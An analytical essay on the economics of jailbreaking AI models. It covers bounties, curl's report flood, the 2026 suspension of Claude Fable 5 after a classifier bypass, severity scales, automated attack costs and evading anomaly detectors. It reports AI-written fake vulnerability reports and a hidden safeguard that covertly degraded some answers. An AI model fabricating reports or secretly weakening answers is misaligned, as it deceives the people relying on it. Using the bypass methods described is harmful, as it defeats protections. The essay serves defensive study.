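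Constitutional Classifiers were not among the 12 defences, so the study doesn't show that they would fail in the same way. Its attackers also had an easier goal, because they had to succeed only once on a single task, while Anthropic's testers needed one method that worked on at least six questions out of eight. When attacking the separate detectors, the search program had access to each detector's confidence score, which an ordinary user wouldn't have. Still, the study is a good reason to disregard the 95% that Anthropic's first paper reports from automated tests and to give more weight to the bounties, in which people could adapt.

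### Testers with a reason not to share

OpenAI used a smaller paid crowd to check a new training method. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5 Mini to give priority to OpenAI's instructions, then the app developer's, then the user's, and last to any text it finds while using a tool. During training, another model continually generated new attacks on it. The researchers then hired 127 remote workers in the United States to attack the original model, the retrained model, and the retrained model with a monitor that checks its answers.

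Each worker tried ten combinations of a system and a type of task. OpenAI set a prize for each combination at $30 per assigned worker, usually $510 for 17 people, and those who succeeded split it. A successful worker therefore got anywhere from $30, if everyone succeeded, to $510, if no one else did. This encouraged people to work on the hard tasks and discouraged them from sharing their methods. Sharing would have made the average tester look more skilled than they were.

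The last column of the table shows the calculated probability that at least one of 17 workers succeeds, assuming they all have the same chance and work independently.

| System | Tasks on which a worker succeeded | Success per attempt | At least one of 17 succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 36.2% | 1.5% | Over 99.9% |
| Retrained model | 11.7% | 0.4% | 88% |
| Retrained model with monitor | 7.1% | 0.2% | 71% |

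For a person working alone, the retrained model with the monitor was about five times as hard to beat as the original. The improvement is much smaller for a group that shares its successes, because every member can use whatever any one of them finds. The figures in the last column are probably too high, since some types of task were harder than others and the successes would cluster on the easy ones. But most of the workers were not specialists, and each made only a few dozen attempts. OpenAI's design was a sensible way to compare models, but it measured the strength of individual attackers, while people who trade jailbreaks on Discord share what they find.

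### What a prize can buy

Someone who finds an exploit can compare the prize with what the exploit would sell for elsewhere. In the opening example, each of 1,000 attackers would gain $140 from an exploit that lasted 30 days, so a finder could in principle sell it to them for up to $140,000. A $35,000 prize attracts people who would never have sold to criminals, but not finders who are willing and able to make that sale. The prize helps only if the people it attracts find the same gaps that criminals would.

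A prize below the criminal price can still be high enough. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) points out that a bounty usually pays for responsible disclosure and enough evidence for the company to act. Buyers of attacks want exclusive access and a method that victims won't notice, which take more work to provide. An honest finder also runs no risk of prison. Companies can therefore buy many findings at bounty prices. Google paid more than $17 million in rewards in 2025, over 40% more than the year before.

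Prizes have to rise as a system improves. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on Anthropic's final system and found one serious weakness. If that weakness had earned the full $35,000, the reward would have been about $20 for each hour the whole crowd worked. If the next weakness takes 10,000 hours to find, the same prize comes to $3.50 an hour, and experts who need the money will do something else. An outsider can't tell whether a bounty attracts no reports because the system is strong or because the prize is too small. A company can tell only by tracking how many hours people spend testing, as Anthropic did.

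How a bounty pays also affects what people look for. The first bounty paid the full reward once an answer had half the detail of an unguarded model's, so nobody had a financial reason to go further. Anthropic later paid a bonus for answers that reached 75% of the unguarded model's detail, and shifted money from narrow attacks to universal ones.

Paid testing probably understates what a large hostile crowd could do. If 1,000 people each spent an hour a day attacking a system, they would match the total effort of the first bounty in less than five days. They could also share partial results, and some might have specialist knowledge that the invited testers lacked. But testers also have advantages over real attackers. Anthropic explained its system to them, told them which answers had counted, and didn't ban them for trying. A real attacker may lose their account after a few suspicious requests,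 and someone without training in chemistry can't easily judge whether an answer is right.

### The cost of sorting reports

A bounty also attracts people who want the money but haven't found a weakness. The defender has to check every report to find the valid ones. If each report takes s hours to check and a share p of them are valid, the defender spends an average of s/p hours checking for each valid one.

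Curl's bug bounty shows how quickly this burden can grow. A small team maintains curl, free software that billions of devices and programs use to transfer data. The project ran the bounty from April 2019 until 31 January 2026, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). It paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or roughly $1,150 each. Root.cz's *Vývojáři jsou zahlcení* reports that more than 15% of submissions were valid until about 2024, but fewer than 5% in 2025. By then, obviously false reports written by AI made up about a fifth of the total. They looked professional but described functions that didn't exist or crashes that had never happened.

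The security team had seven people, and three or four of them reviewed each report, according to Хакер's *Bug bounty программа Curl закрывается из-за ИИ-слопа* (2026). A review took between 30 minutes and three hours. If each report took three hours of the team's time in total, the team would have spent 20 hours per real vulnerability when 15% of reports were valid, and 60 hours when 5% were. At $50 an hour, sorting reports in 2025 would have cost $3,000 per vulnerability, more than twice what the finder received.

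In January 2026, curl's bug bounty received seven reports within 16 hours. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, said that some described real bugs but none was a vulnerability, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project*. The project then closed the bounty. In its new policy, reproduced in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, it blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". Root.cz notes that the number of reports fell markedly after the payments ended. In March, curl returned to HackerOne without offering rewards. The same month, HackerOne stopped accepting new reports for the Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid $1.54 million for flaws in free software since 2012, explaining that the balance between finding flaws and the capacity to fix them had shifted.

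A refundable deposit might have allowed curl to keep paying for bug reports. An AI-written report with a 1% chance of earning $1,150 brings its sender $11.50 on average. If the sender forfeited a $12 deposit whenever the team rejected a report, he would lose money on average, while a careful researcher who is right half the time would hardly notice the charge. But like electronic stamps for email, a deposit needs a payment system and may put off honest beginners.

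During 2026, the reports improved in quality and kept arriving. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), a talk from 6 October, Stenberg described a large volume of mostly accurate reports with few fabrications. Many concern ordinary bugs that pose no danger, and several people often send the same report because they run the same tools. Each still takes hours or days to assess, and the better ones take longer because reviewers can't dismiss them at a glance. Fixing the bug is usually quick. In *ignore the slop* (2026), he explained that ignoring anything written with AI, as people had advised him to do, would leave users exposed to real vulnerabilities.

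Ending curl's bug bounty removed the reason to invent problems, but it couldn't reduce the number of real ones that people find at almost no cost with AI tools and report for free. Anthropic was better protected in its bounties because it chose whom to invite and could use a program to grade the answers that a reported jailbreak produced. The curl maintainers still have to judge for themselves whether a bug endangers anyone.

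Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, and it handles only the more serious ones in private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, attributes the change entirely to a flood of reports that had overloaded the main developers. More than 90% of submissions in recent years would have fallen below the threshold for private handling. Anyone can now help assess and fix these minor flaws, but attackers can also read the reports, sometimes before a fix exists. The project is accepting this risk to save its developers' time for the serious flaws.

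## The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Curl's maintainers could decide for themselves how serious a reported flaw was. In June 2026, the US government made that decision for Anthropic, after Amazon researchers got past the safeguards on its newest model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic considered the finding minor, but the government imposed export controls, and Anthropic withdrew the model from every customer for more than 18 days.

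### Release and the first claimed bypass

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same model, which Anthropic says finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was available to everyone, so Anthropic added classifiers for cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice, and a weaker model (initially Claude Opus 4.8) answers instead. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

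Before the release, Anthropic's staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Some early users thought the classifiers blocked too much. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, as calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". More anger came from a hidden safeguard that deliberately weakened Fable 5's answers to some requests about building advanced AI models. Users had no way to tell when this happened. Anthropic estimated that it affected about 0.03% of traffic. Facebook had hidden its decisions from suspected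 phishers, whereas this safeguard could mislead paying researchers. Anthropic apologised the day after the release and promised to make the restriction visible.

Soon after the release, someone known online as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got around the model's restrictions by using several AI agents together. The evidence was screenshots of answers on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of these answers and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also said that Pliny had worn down the model's own refusals without defeating the separate classifiers. But Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) says the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". They disagree partly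 about what counts as a bypass, since getting a model to talk about a forbidden subject is much easier than getting an answer that would help an expert carry out an attack.

### The order of 12 June

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon told senior officials about a different bypass, according to a Politico report summarised in *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* (Financial Express). Its researchers had used a series of prompts to get restricted information about cyberattacks. A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*, names Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, among the technology leaders who raised concerns that week. Amazon's public statement said only that governments often ask large cloud providers about security risks and that it doesn't share the details of those discussions.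 The statement gave no opinion on how serious the finding was.

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic, the letter didn't explain the national security concern.

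David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the administration's side on social media the next day. According to a Reuters story in Insider.gr's *Amazon*, he wrote that officials had acted reluctantly, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused either to fix the jailbreak or to withdraw the model. He hoped that Anthropic would solve the problem and that Fable 5 could then return. Semafor reported another concern, that a group linked to China might already have used the same method, but it was unclear what evidence officials had. Anthropic said that officials had never mentioned this concern to it.

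Reports also conflict about how much warning Anthropic had. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source familiar with Anthropic's position told Fortune that the company got 90 minutes' notice and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. Both accounts could be true if the earlier talks were about the bypass and nobody mentioned an order.

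Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. It argued that if every company had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, this would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Some people who favour export controls on AI were also puzzled. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told Reuters that the order was "not well thought-out", because it stopped even Anthropic's Canadian and British employees from doing research. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised other AI developers and their customers to consider whether they too needed a way to check users' nationality. Companies that had nothing to do with the jailbreak would then pay for such checks.

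### The repair and the lost weeks

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the next two weeks. The company studied the report with Amazon and the government and trained a new classifier to block the technique. The government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 went back on sale the next day.

Anthropic says that its new classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that what still gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. It gives no figure for reworded versions of the technique. Reworded attacks often got past the safeguard that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in 2023.

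Anthropic also writes that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's summary of their opinion is accurate, testers in the department that imposed the controls thought well of the safeguards that Amazon got past.

The new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Users had already complained that the first version was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

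Anthropic hasn't said what the update or the suspension cost, but the update was almost certainly far cheaper. Suppose 20 engineers worked on it for 14 days at $2,000 a day each, for a total of $560,000. The suspension cost more than this if it reduced Anthropic's profit by just over $30,000 a day. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", so the loss was probably many times larger, even though customers could still pay for Anthropic's other models.

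In the opening example, most of the loss comes from what attackers do before an update stops them. In the Fable 5 case, nobody has publicly shown that an attacker used the technique, and nearly all the known loss came from the government's response. If governments react this way to narrow findings, a jailbreak may be worth more to someone who wants to hurt the company than to someone who wants to use the model's answers. Companies also have a reason to block more than they think the danger justifies.

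The government could still have been right to act. Suppose a suspension costs Anthropic and its customers $100 million, and a serious attack made with the model's help would cost $10 billion. The suspension is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of such an attack by more than one percentage point. Officials had seen one bypass and could not know what else the method would work on. They could also lift a suspension later, whereas the damage from an attack might be permanent.

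### Whether the finding was serious

Anthropic's main defence was that suspending Fable 5 did nothing to reduce that chance, because an attacker could have used other models instead. It described the technique as little more than asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. In its tests, weaker models such as Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of them, and all eight other models tested on this task could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model.

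This is good evidence that the outputs in the report were not dangerous in themselves, but weaker evidence about the method, since the same prompts might have produced something worse from different code. Anthropic also ran the comparison itself and doesn't describe how. A model finds a flaw more easily if someone has already narrowed down where to look, so the result depends on how much help the weaker models had.

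Anthropic's own policy makes the finding hard to place. After the model's return, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should block, in four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water supplies | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, testing a client's defences by breaking in, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
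| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, studying logs | Allow |

"Dual use" means that both attackers and defenders need the skill. Finding the vulnerabilities described in Amazon's report is low-risk under Anthropic's categories if weaker models can find them too. But the code that exploited one of them looks like exploit writing, which Anthropic classes as high-risk and says it blocks. The code may have been harmless, but a safeguard meant to block that kind of output failed to do so. Anthropic could therefore reasonably call the result minor, while the government saw a failure that needed fixing.

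### What a safety margin costs

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests it believes are harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

An invented example shows how this protects against small jailbreaks. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100, and only requests scoring 70 or more would help an attacker do serious harm. With no margin, the classifier blocks everything from 70 up. A jailbreak that disguises a request and lowers its score by 15 points then lets through dangerous requests that should have scored between 70 and 85. If the classifier blocks everything from 50 up, the same disguise works only on requests that should have scored between 50 and 65, none of which is dangerous. An attacker now needs a disguise that lowers the score by more than 20 points to get a dangerous request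 through.

Legitimate users lose something to this safety margin every day, even if nobody attacks. If 10 million requests arrive daily and 2% of them score between 50 and 70, the classifier blocks 200,000 requests that would have done no serious harm, and the weaker model answers them instead. If its answer is worth 10 cents less to the user on average, users lose $20,000 in value a day, as much as the defender in the opening example paid once for an entire update.

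Other parts of the defence also have running costs. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and says this policy "carries real costs for us with customers". It is creating a team to watch for reported jailbreaks day and night.

In its June account, Anthropic called a jailbreak minor if it worked only on requests in the margin or, sometimes, ambiguous ones. It thought every jailbreak reported for Fable 5 up to then was minor. But a margin protects only against disguises that lower a request's score slightly. If a jailbreak makes a plainly dangerous request look like routine debugging, the classifier will allow it however large the margin is. A patient attacker might also combine several individually harmless answers.

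### Loosening the biology classifier

Anthropic set its widest safety margin in biology, releasing Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including many about symptoms and laboratory results. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company's tests had shown that the model could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon. Such a person is hard to tell from a medical researcher because both may need the same knowledge. The makers of a live vaccine, for example, have to grow the pathogen it protects against. A more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months, so Anthropic began with a crude one.

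On 7 August the company announced a replacement classifier that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Staff had spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's plain-language constitution to describe permitted uses in more detail. They consulted experts inside and outside the company, then retrained the classifier on new examples.

A company can reduce false positives by allowing more borderline requests, which also helps attackers, or by training a classifier that separates harmless requests from dangerous ones more accurately. Anthropic says it did the second and checked that the new classifier still generally stops harmful and dual-use requests. But the gain for users is clearer than the effect on security, because the announcement gives a figure only for the fallbacks, not for the dangerous requests the old and new versions missed or for how well each resists jailbreaks.

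Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 was unsuitable for professional biology research. A classifier that sees only the text can do little to fix this, because a legitimate virologist and an attacker might send the same question. Anthropic has also set up a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals access to several Claude models with looser biology safeguards. Checking who they are also costs money, but it affects far fewer people than filtering everyone's questions.

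### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The dispute in June was hard to settle partly because companies and governments had no common measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Security professionals have long had one for ordinary software flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that because nobody can fully solve the problem of jailbreaks, organisations need a similar standard to decide what to deal with first.

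Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale in early July, after working on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Staff score a jailbreak on four axes, which correspond fairly closely to terms in the cost model, N(vL − a) > D:

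| Axis | Scores high if | Scores low if | In the cost model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | The output greatly speeds up even experts | Existing tools or weaker models do as well | Value to each attacker (v) |
| Breadth | One method works for many targets and kinds of attack | It works for a single vulnerability | Value (v) and possible users (N) |
| Ease of weaponization | One prompt works on the first or second try | Each attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | Per-use cost (a) |
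| Discoverability | The method is public | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | How many attackers have it (N) |

Ease of weaponization measures how much effort an attack takes for someone who already has the method. If each attack takes three hours of an expert's time at $50 an hour, it costs $150, and few people will bother for a small gain. If one copied prompt is enough, the cost is close to zero. Discoverability mainly shows how far the exploit has spread, though it also reflects how hard the method is to find independently. A jailbreak that scores zero on this axis today gets the full score once someone posts it on a forum, even though neither the model nor the method has changed. Staff would therefore have to rescore old reports as well as score new ones.

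None of the four axes scores the exploit's lifetime, L, although it often matters more than anything else in the cost model. Anthropic accounts for it only by judgement. The sum of the four scores sets a minimum level, which staff can raise but not lower. Reasons for raising it include that a jailbreak will take a long time to fix, or that it has produced something severe in itself, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software.

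Another problem is that Anthropic's scale adds scores, so a well-known and easy jailbreak can get a fairly high total even if it gives attackers very little new capability. In the cost model, the number of users multiplies the gain to each, so many users who each gain almost nothing do little harm. Anthropic makes an exception only when the capability gain is zero, in which case scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

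An appendix applies this rule to Log4Shell, a real flaw in a free logging component used by many programs, which became public in December 2021. Anthropic first imagines that a jailbreak had led an AI model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, so the capability gain would have been large. If the method could find only this one flaw, it would have scored zero for breadth, but staff could have raised the final level because the flaw was new, critical and in widely used software. Anthropic then imagines a jailbreak that gets a present-day model to find the same flaw. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

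Measuring a jailbreak against the alternatives makes economic sense, because an attacker gains only what he couldn't have got elsewhere. But it also makes a company's jailbreaks look less serious when its competitors have weak safeguards. The rule would have settled the June dispute in Anthropic's favour, because if weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the finding was CJS-0, however easily the researchers had got past the classifiers. Anthropic drafted the scale just after the 18-day suspension of its newest model, so people outside the company should check both the rule and any claim that a capability was already available.

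### From July to December 2026

Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne where researchers can report possible cybersecurity jailbreaks for Fable 5. *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, describes it as a bug bounty that uses the new scale, and notes that OpenAI's bounty for ChatGPT still excluded jailbreaks. Anthropic's two announcements of the programme don't mention a reward. By December 2026, the company didn't appear to have published how many reports it had received or how it had scored them, so it is hard to judge whether the programme is finding the jailbreaks that attackers would find.

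The best outside evidence on Fable 5 comes from FAR.AI's automated tests in July. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that a search found universal jailbreaks for two rival models for less than $300 each but found none for Fable 5, which put the cost of finding one above $14,200. The search combined only publicly documented techniques. It also failed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak got that model to help with cyberattacks. A more inventive attacker might therefore still find a jailbreak for Fable 5.

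In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped to found, published version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls it "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's draft, though Tom's Hardware couldn't confirm that Anthropic had helped write it. The forum scores nearly the same four qualities as the draft, each from zero to three. It made two useful changes. The capability gain now limits how far the other scores can raise or lower the result, which addresses the case of a well-known jailbreak that adds little capability. The discovery score also counts what an attacker must spend on computing or special access, which brings it closer to measuring discovery cost.

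The forum is accepting comments until 21 December and has advised companies not to rely on the framework before then. If a developer and a government disagreed about a jailbreak in early December, they would still have no shared scale to use.

By then Anthropic had moved on to Claude Fable 5.2. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan, an AI safety company, tested leading models and found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. The article doesn't give Fable 5.2's result on that test.

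## Automated attackers and what they cost

In FAR.AI's July tests, a program found universal jailbreaks for two AI models for less than $300 each. At $50 an hour, $300 would pay for six hours of an expert's time. At that price, an attacker may not need other people to share the cost of a search.

In the opening example, an exploit that cost $10,000 to find was worth $140 to each attacker if it lasted 30 days, so the search was profitable only for a group of at least 72. If a program can find the same exploit for $100, a single attacker profits. He doesn't have to wait for someone else to find it, and he can keep it to himself, which gives the defender fewer chances to notice it.

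A cheap search doesn't help an attacker if the exploit it finds stops working too soon. If the exploit lasts five days, the search has to cost less than $15 to be worth running. If it lasts two days, even a free search isn't worth running unless automation also lowers the cost of each use.

### Counting computation instead of attempts

Most studies of jailbreaks report how often an attack succeeds within a fixed number of tries. Suppose one model gives a forbidden answer on the first try and another only on the tenth. With a limit of ten tries, the attack has a 100% success rate against both, although the second model took ten times as many tries. Some tries also take more computation than others, since one program may send a ready-made prompt while another does a long calculation before each attempt.

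Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured effort by the number of arithmetic operations an attack uses. Running L tokens of text through a model with N parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes about 2NL operations. The count covers the model under attack, any model that helps write the attack, and a judge model that decides whether the answer is harmful. The researchers turned these counts into a risk-compute curve in three steps:

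1. For each forbidden request, the program makes up to ten attempts and stops at the first success.
2. For each limit on the number of attempts, the researchers calculate the share of requests on which the program has succeeded and the average number of operations it has used per request.
3. They plot the share against the operations. A curve that rises steeply belongs to a model that is cheap to break.

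The tests covered ten open models with at most 8 billion parameters and used three kinds of attack. The first picks from a list of known jailbreak templates, and the second has another AI model rewrite the request after each refusal. The third uses the target's internal calculations to search for text that gets past its training, so the attacker needs a copy of the model. The table gives the computation, in trillions of operations, needed to succeed on half of 200 forbidden requests.

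| Model | Templates | Rewriting | Search using internals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 8.2 | 15.5 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 22.8 | 38.9 | 400 |
| Tulu 3, after the first stage of chat training | 52.4 | Not reached | Not reached |
| Tulu 3, final version | 25.7 | 72.4 | 504 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 21.2 | 31.3 | Not reached |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters, with extra safety training | 24.5 | 44.8 | 189 |

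Templates were the cheapest attack on every model, partly because people had already found them. The figures include the cost of trying a template but not the cost of inventing it.

Breaking the larger Qwen2.5 model by searching its internals seems 20 times as hard as breaking the smallest. But the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each attempt uses about 15 times as much computing. Greater resistance therefore explains only about a one-third increase in effort. Training had less predictable effects. The later stages of Tulu 3's training halved the computing needed to break it with templates, and extra safety training made Qwen3 easier to break by the method that uses the most computing.

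The amount of computing an attack needed also varied with the subject. For the safety-trained Qwen3, templates needed about five times as much computing to get harassment as to get help with cybercrime. Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect that safety training includes far more examples of some harms than others. The paper's text and one of its captions give different lists of the harms that took less computing to obtain after safety training, but both include cybercrime. An average over all subjects would therefore overstate how well this model resists someone who wants to break into computers.

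All these attacks are cheap. The most expensive kind took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or 1.5 to 5 cents per request at an assumed $1 an hour. If the target is a company's chatbot, the company pays for some of the computing.

The table's totals may leave out the judge. By the paper's formula, a single call to the judge would take about 29 trillion operations, more than several of those totals. If the judge is left out, the gap in compute between the attacks is narrower than it looks. The models were also small and had no separate classifiers protecting them, and the attacks didn't adapt to their defences. FAR.AI spent more than $14,200 on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, so the price of a search depends far more on the defence than these results suggest.

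An attacker without a copy of the target can search on a different model and hope the result carries over. When the researchers tried this, the attack succeeded on 15% of requests, and more computing barely helped. But the target's owner can't see the search, just as mail providers couldn't see spammers testing drafts on their own copies of SpamAssassin.

### Whether a program loses the crowd's variety

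At these prices, one person can make as many attempts as a large crowd, but the attempts are useful only if they differ. Suppose each approach has a 2% chance of working, and an approach that fails once always fails. Trying a hundred different approaches gives an 87% chance that at least one works, while trying ten approaches ten times each gives only an 18% chance.

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, trained one AI model to attack and another to resist, updating them in turn. The attacker earned a reward for getting harmful answers, and the defender for withholding them and for helping with harmless requests. The resulting defenders were about as safe as those from rival methods and stayed useful. But the attacks grew more alike over time, and two recent techniques meant to prevent this made no difference.

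*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), a follow-up with different models, found that three attackers kept only 61% to 63% of their original variety after 24 updates. A program converts each attack into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. The variety score is the average distance between attacks on the same request, divided by that average before training.

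Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, then looked for the cause. In each iteration, the attacker wrote 16 attacks on each of 96 forbidden requests. A classifier judged the defender's answers, and training made the successful attacks more likely and the failed ones less likely. After every two iterations, the defender learned to refuse some of the attacks that had worked. A second run left the defender unchanged, and a third halved the size of the attacker's adjustments. All three runs started with the same attacker, whose attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time.

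| Run | Variety left after 12 iterations | Variety left after 24 | Success rate after 24, against the original defender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defender updated | 89.1% | 55.2% | 83.7% |
| Defender unchanged | 49.6% | 51.9% | 67.3% |
| Defender updated, attacker adjusted half as much | 99.5% | 70.5% | 53.4% |

A new attack succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often if the most similar attack from the previous iteration had worked than if it had failed. This was also true when the defender never changed, so the attacker would have had reason to concentrate on certain patterns even then.

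Updating the defender delayed the loss of variety by about six iterations but didn't prevent it. The updates also didn't make earlier successful attacks less useful for predicting what would work next. By the end, the defender had learned to favour refusal on its training examples, yet 57% to 65% of the attacker's new attempts got through. Separate detectors had done much better when Peng, Piet and their colleagues retrained them on observed jailbreaks. Each of Tava's updates used at most 64 attacks, so heavier training might have given the defender a larger advantage.

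In the last iterations of the run with an updated defender, more than 80% of the attacks began with the same four words. Attacks with other openings still succeeded about half the time, so the program had largely stopped using approaches that worked. Repeatedly finding the same gap is a bigger problem for a company testing its own model than for an attacker, because the company wants to find every gap and an attacker needs only one.

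Running several copies of one attacking program may not restore the variety, because the copies can duplicate each other's work. In Tava's three earlier runs, which had different random starting points, attacks that framed the request as hypothetical grew from 7% or 8% of the total to between 41% and 74%. Rewarding an attacker for novelty might help, but Tava didn't test this.

The study compares software only with its own earlier versions, not with people. It has one run for each condition, and the results of the first two runs in the table already differed by the second iteration, when their settings were still the same. The attacks also became longer, which explains part of the measured loss. In the first run, adjusting for length raises the final figure from 55% to 68%. In the contest held by Nasr and colleagues, the human crowd beat the search program.

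### Rules against a picture of normal behaviour

A defender who can't predict an attacker's next approach can try to learn what ordinary activity looks like and flag everything else. Luo (2026) argues in *Whetstones* that this changes what an attacker must do to evade detection. An attacker can get past a rule that blocks programs with a certain name by changing the name. To get past a statistical baseline, a description of normal behaviour learned from data, the attacker supposedly has to look normal in every respect the defender observes.

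Luo tested this on an isolated network of virtual machines, using malware that could vary its timing, its name and where it stored its files. The detector recorded each event on a machine as eight features, such as the program, the user and the time since the last event. A small language model learned which combinations were normal. Other components compared events with known attacks and checked whether a program acted at suspiciously regular intervals. In the later tests, the defence shut down the malware it found, and Luo used the variants that survived to choose which ones to try next.

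Luo barely tested the claim about rules. Luo ran six variants against rule-based tools at two levels of defence, and the tools raised no alerts, so no variant had to change to escape detection. The closest evidence is a single incident in which a disguise name triggered a rule in a commercial product, and Luo corrected the flaw.

The whole detector flagged 93% of the malware's events, mostly through its check for regular timing, which flagged 89.7% on its own. The baseline alone flagged 0.4%. In the same test, the whole detector also flagged 24.7% of ordinary events. The false positive rate of 3.84% in the paper's summary comes from new machines after 20 minutes of calibration.

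The malware escaped the timing check without slowing down when its pauses became more irregular but kept the same average length. Luo had expected that malware could escape the check only by working more slowly.

The baseline then proved more useful than its 0.4% suggests. About 9% of the program's events looked unusual, compared with 2.7% of ordinary ones. That is too small a difference to judge any single event, but it becomes clear over several hundred. Let q be the share of ordinary events that look unusual, and let Δ be the amount by which the attacker's share exceeds it. The number of events the defender needs to see is approximately

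N* = (z₁ + z₂)² · q(1 − q)/Δ².

The two z values depend on the false alarm rate the defender will accept and the detection rate he wants. With one false alarm per million tests and a 90% chance of detection, z₁ + z₂ is about 6.03. With q at 2.7% and Δ at 6.3 percentage points, N* is about 240 events.

Working slowly doesn't reduce this number if the defender keeps adding up the evidence. But if the attacker halves Δ by choosing more ordinary commands, N* rises fourfold to about 960. He therefore only has to match normal behaviour closely enough to finish his task before the evidence accumulates.

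In the last full round of tests, one of eight variants survived all three of its ten-minute runs, finished its tasks and escaped detection in six patrols. It had mainly changed its timing and where it stored its files. The patrols checked timing, and a separate sweep looked for known traces on the disk, so the variant had to defeat two checks rather than match all eight features. Features that the defender records but doesn't use to stop anything add no work for the attacker.

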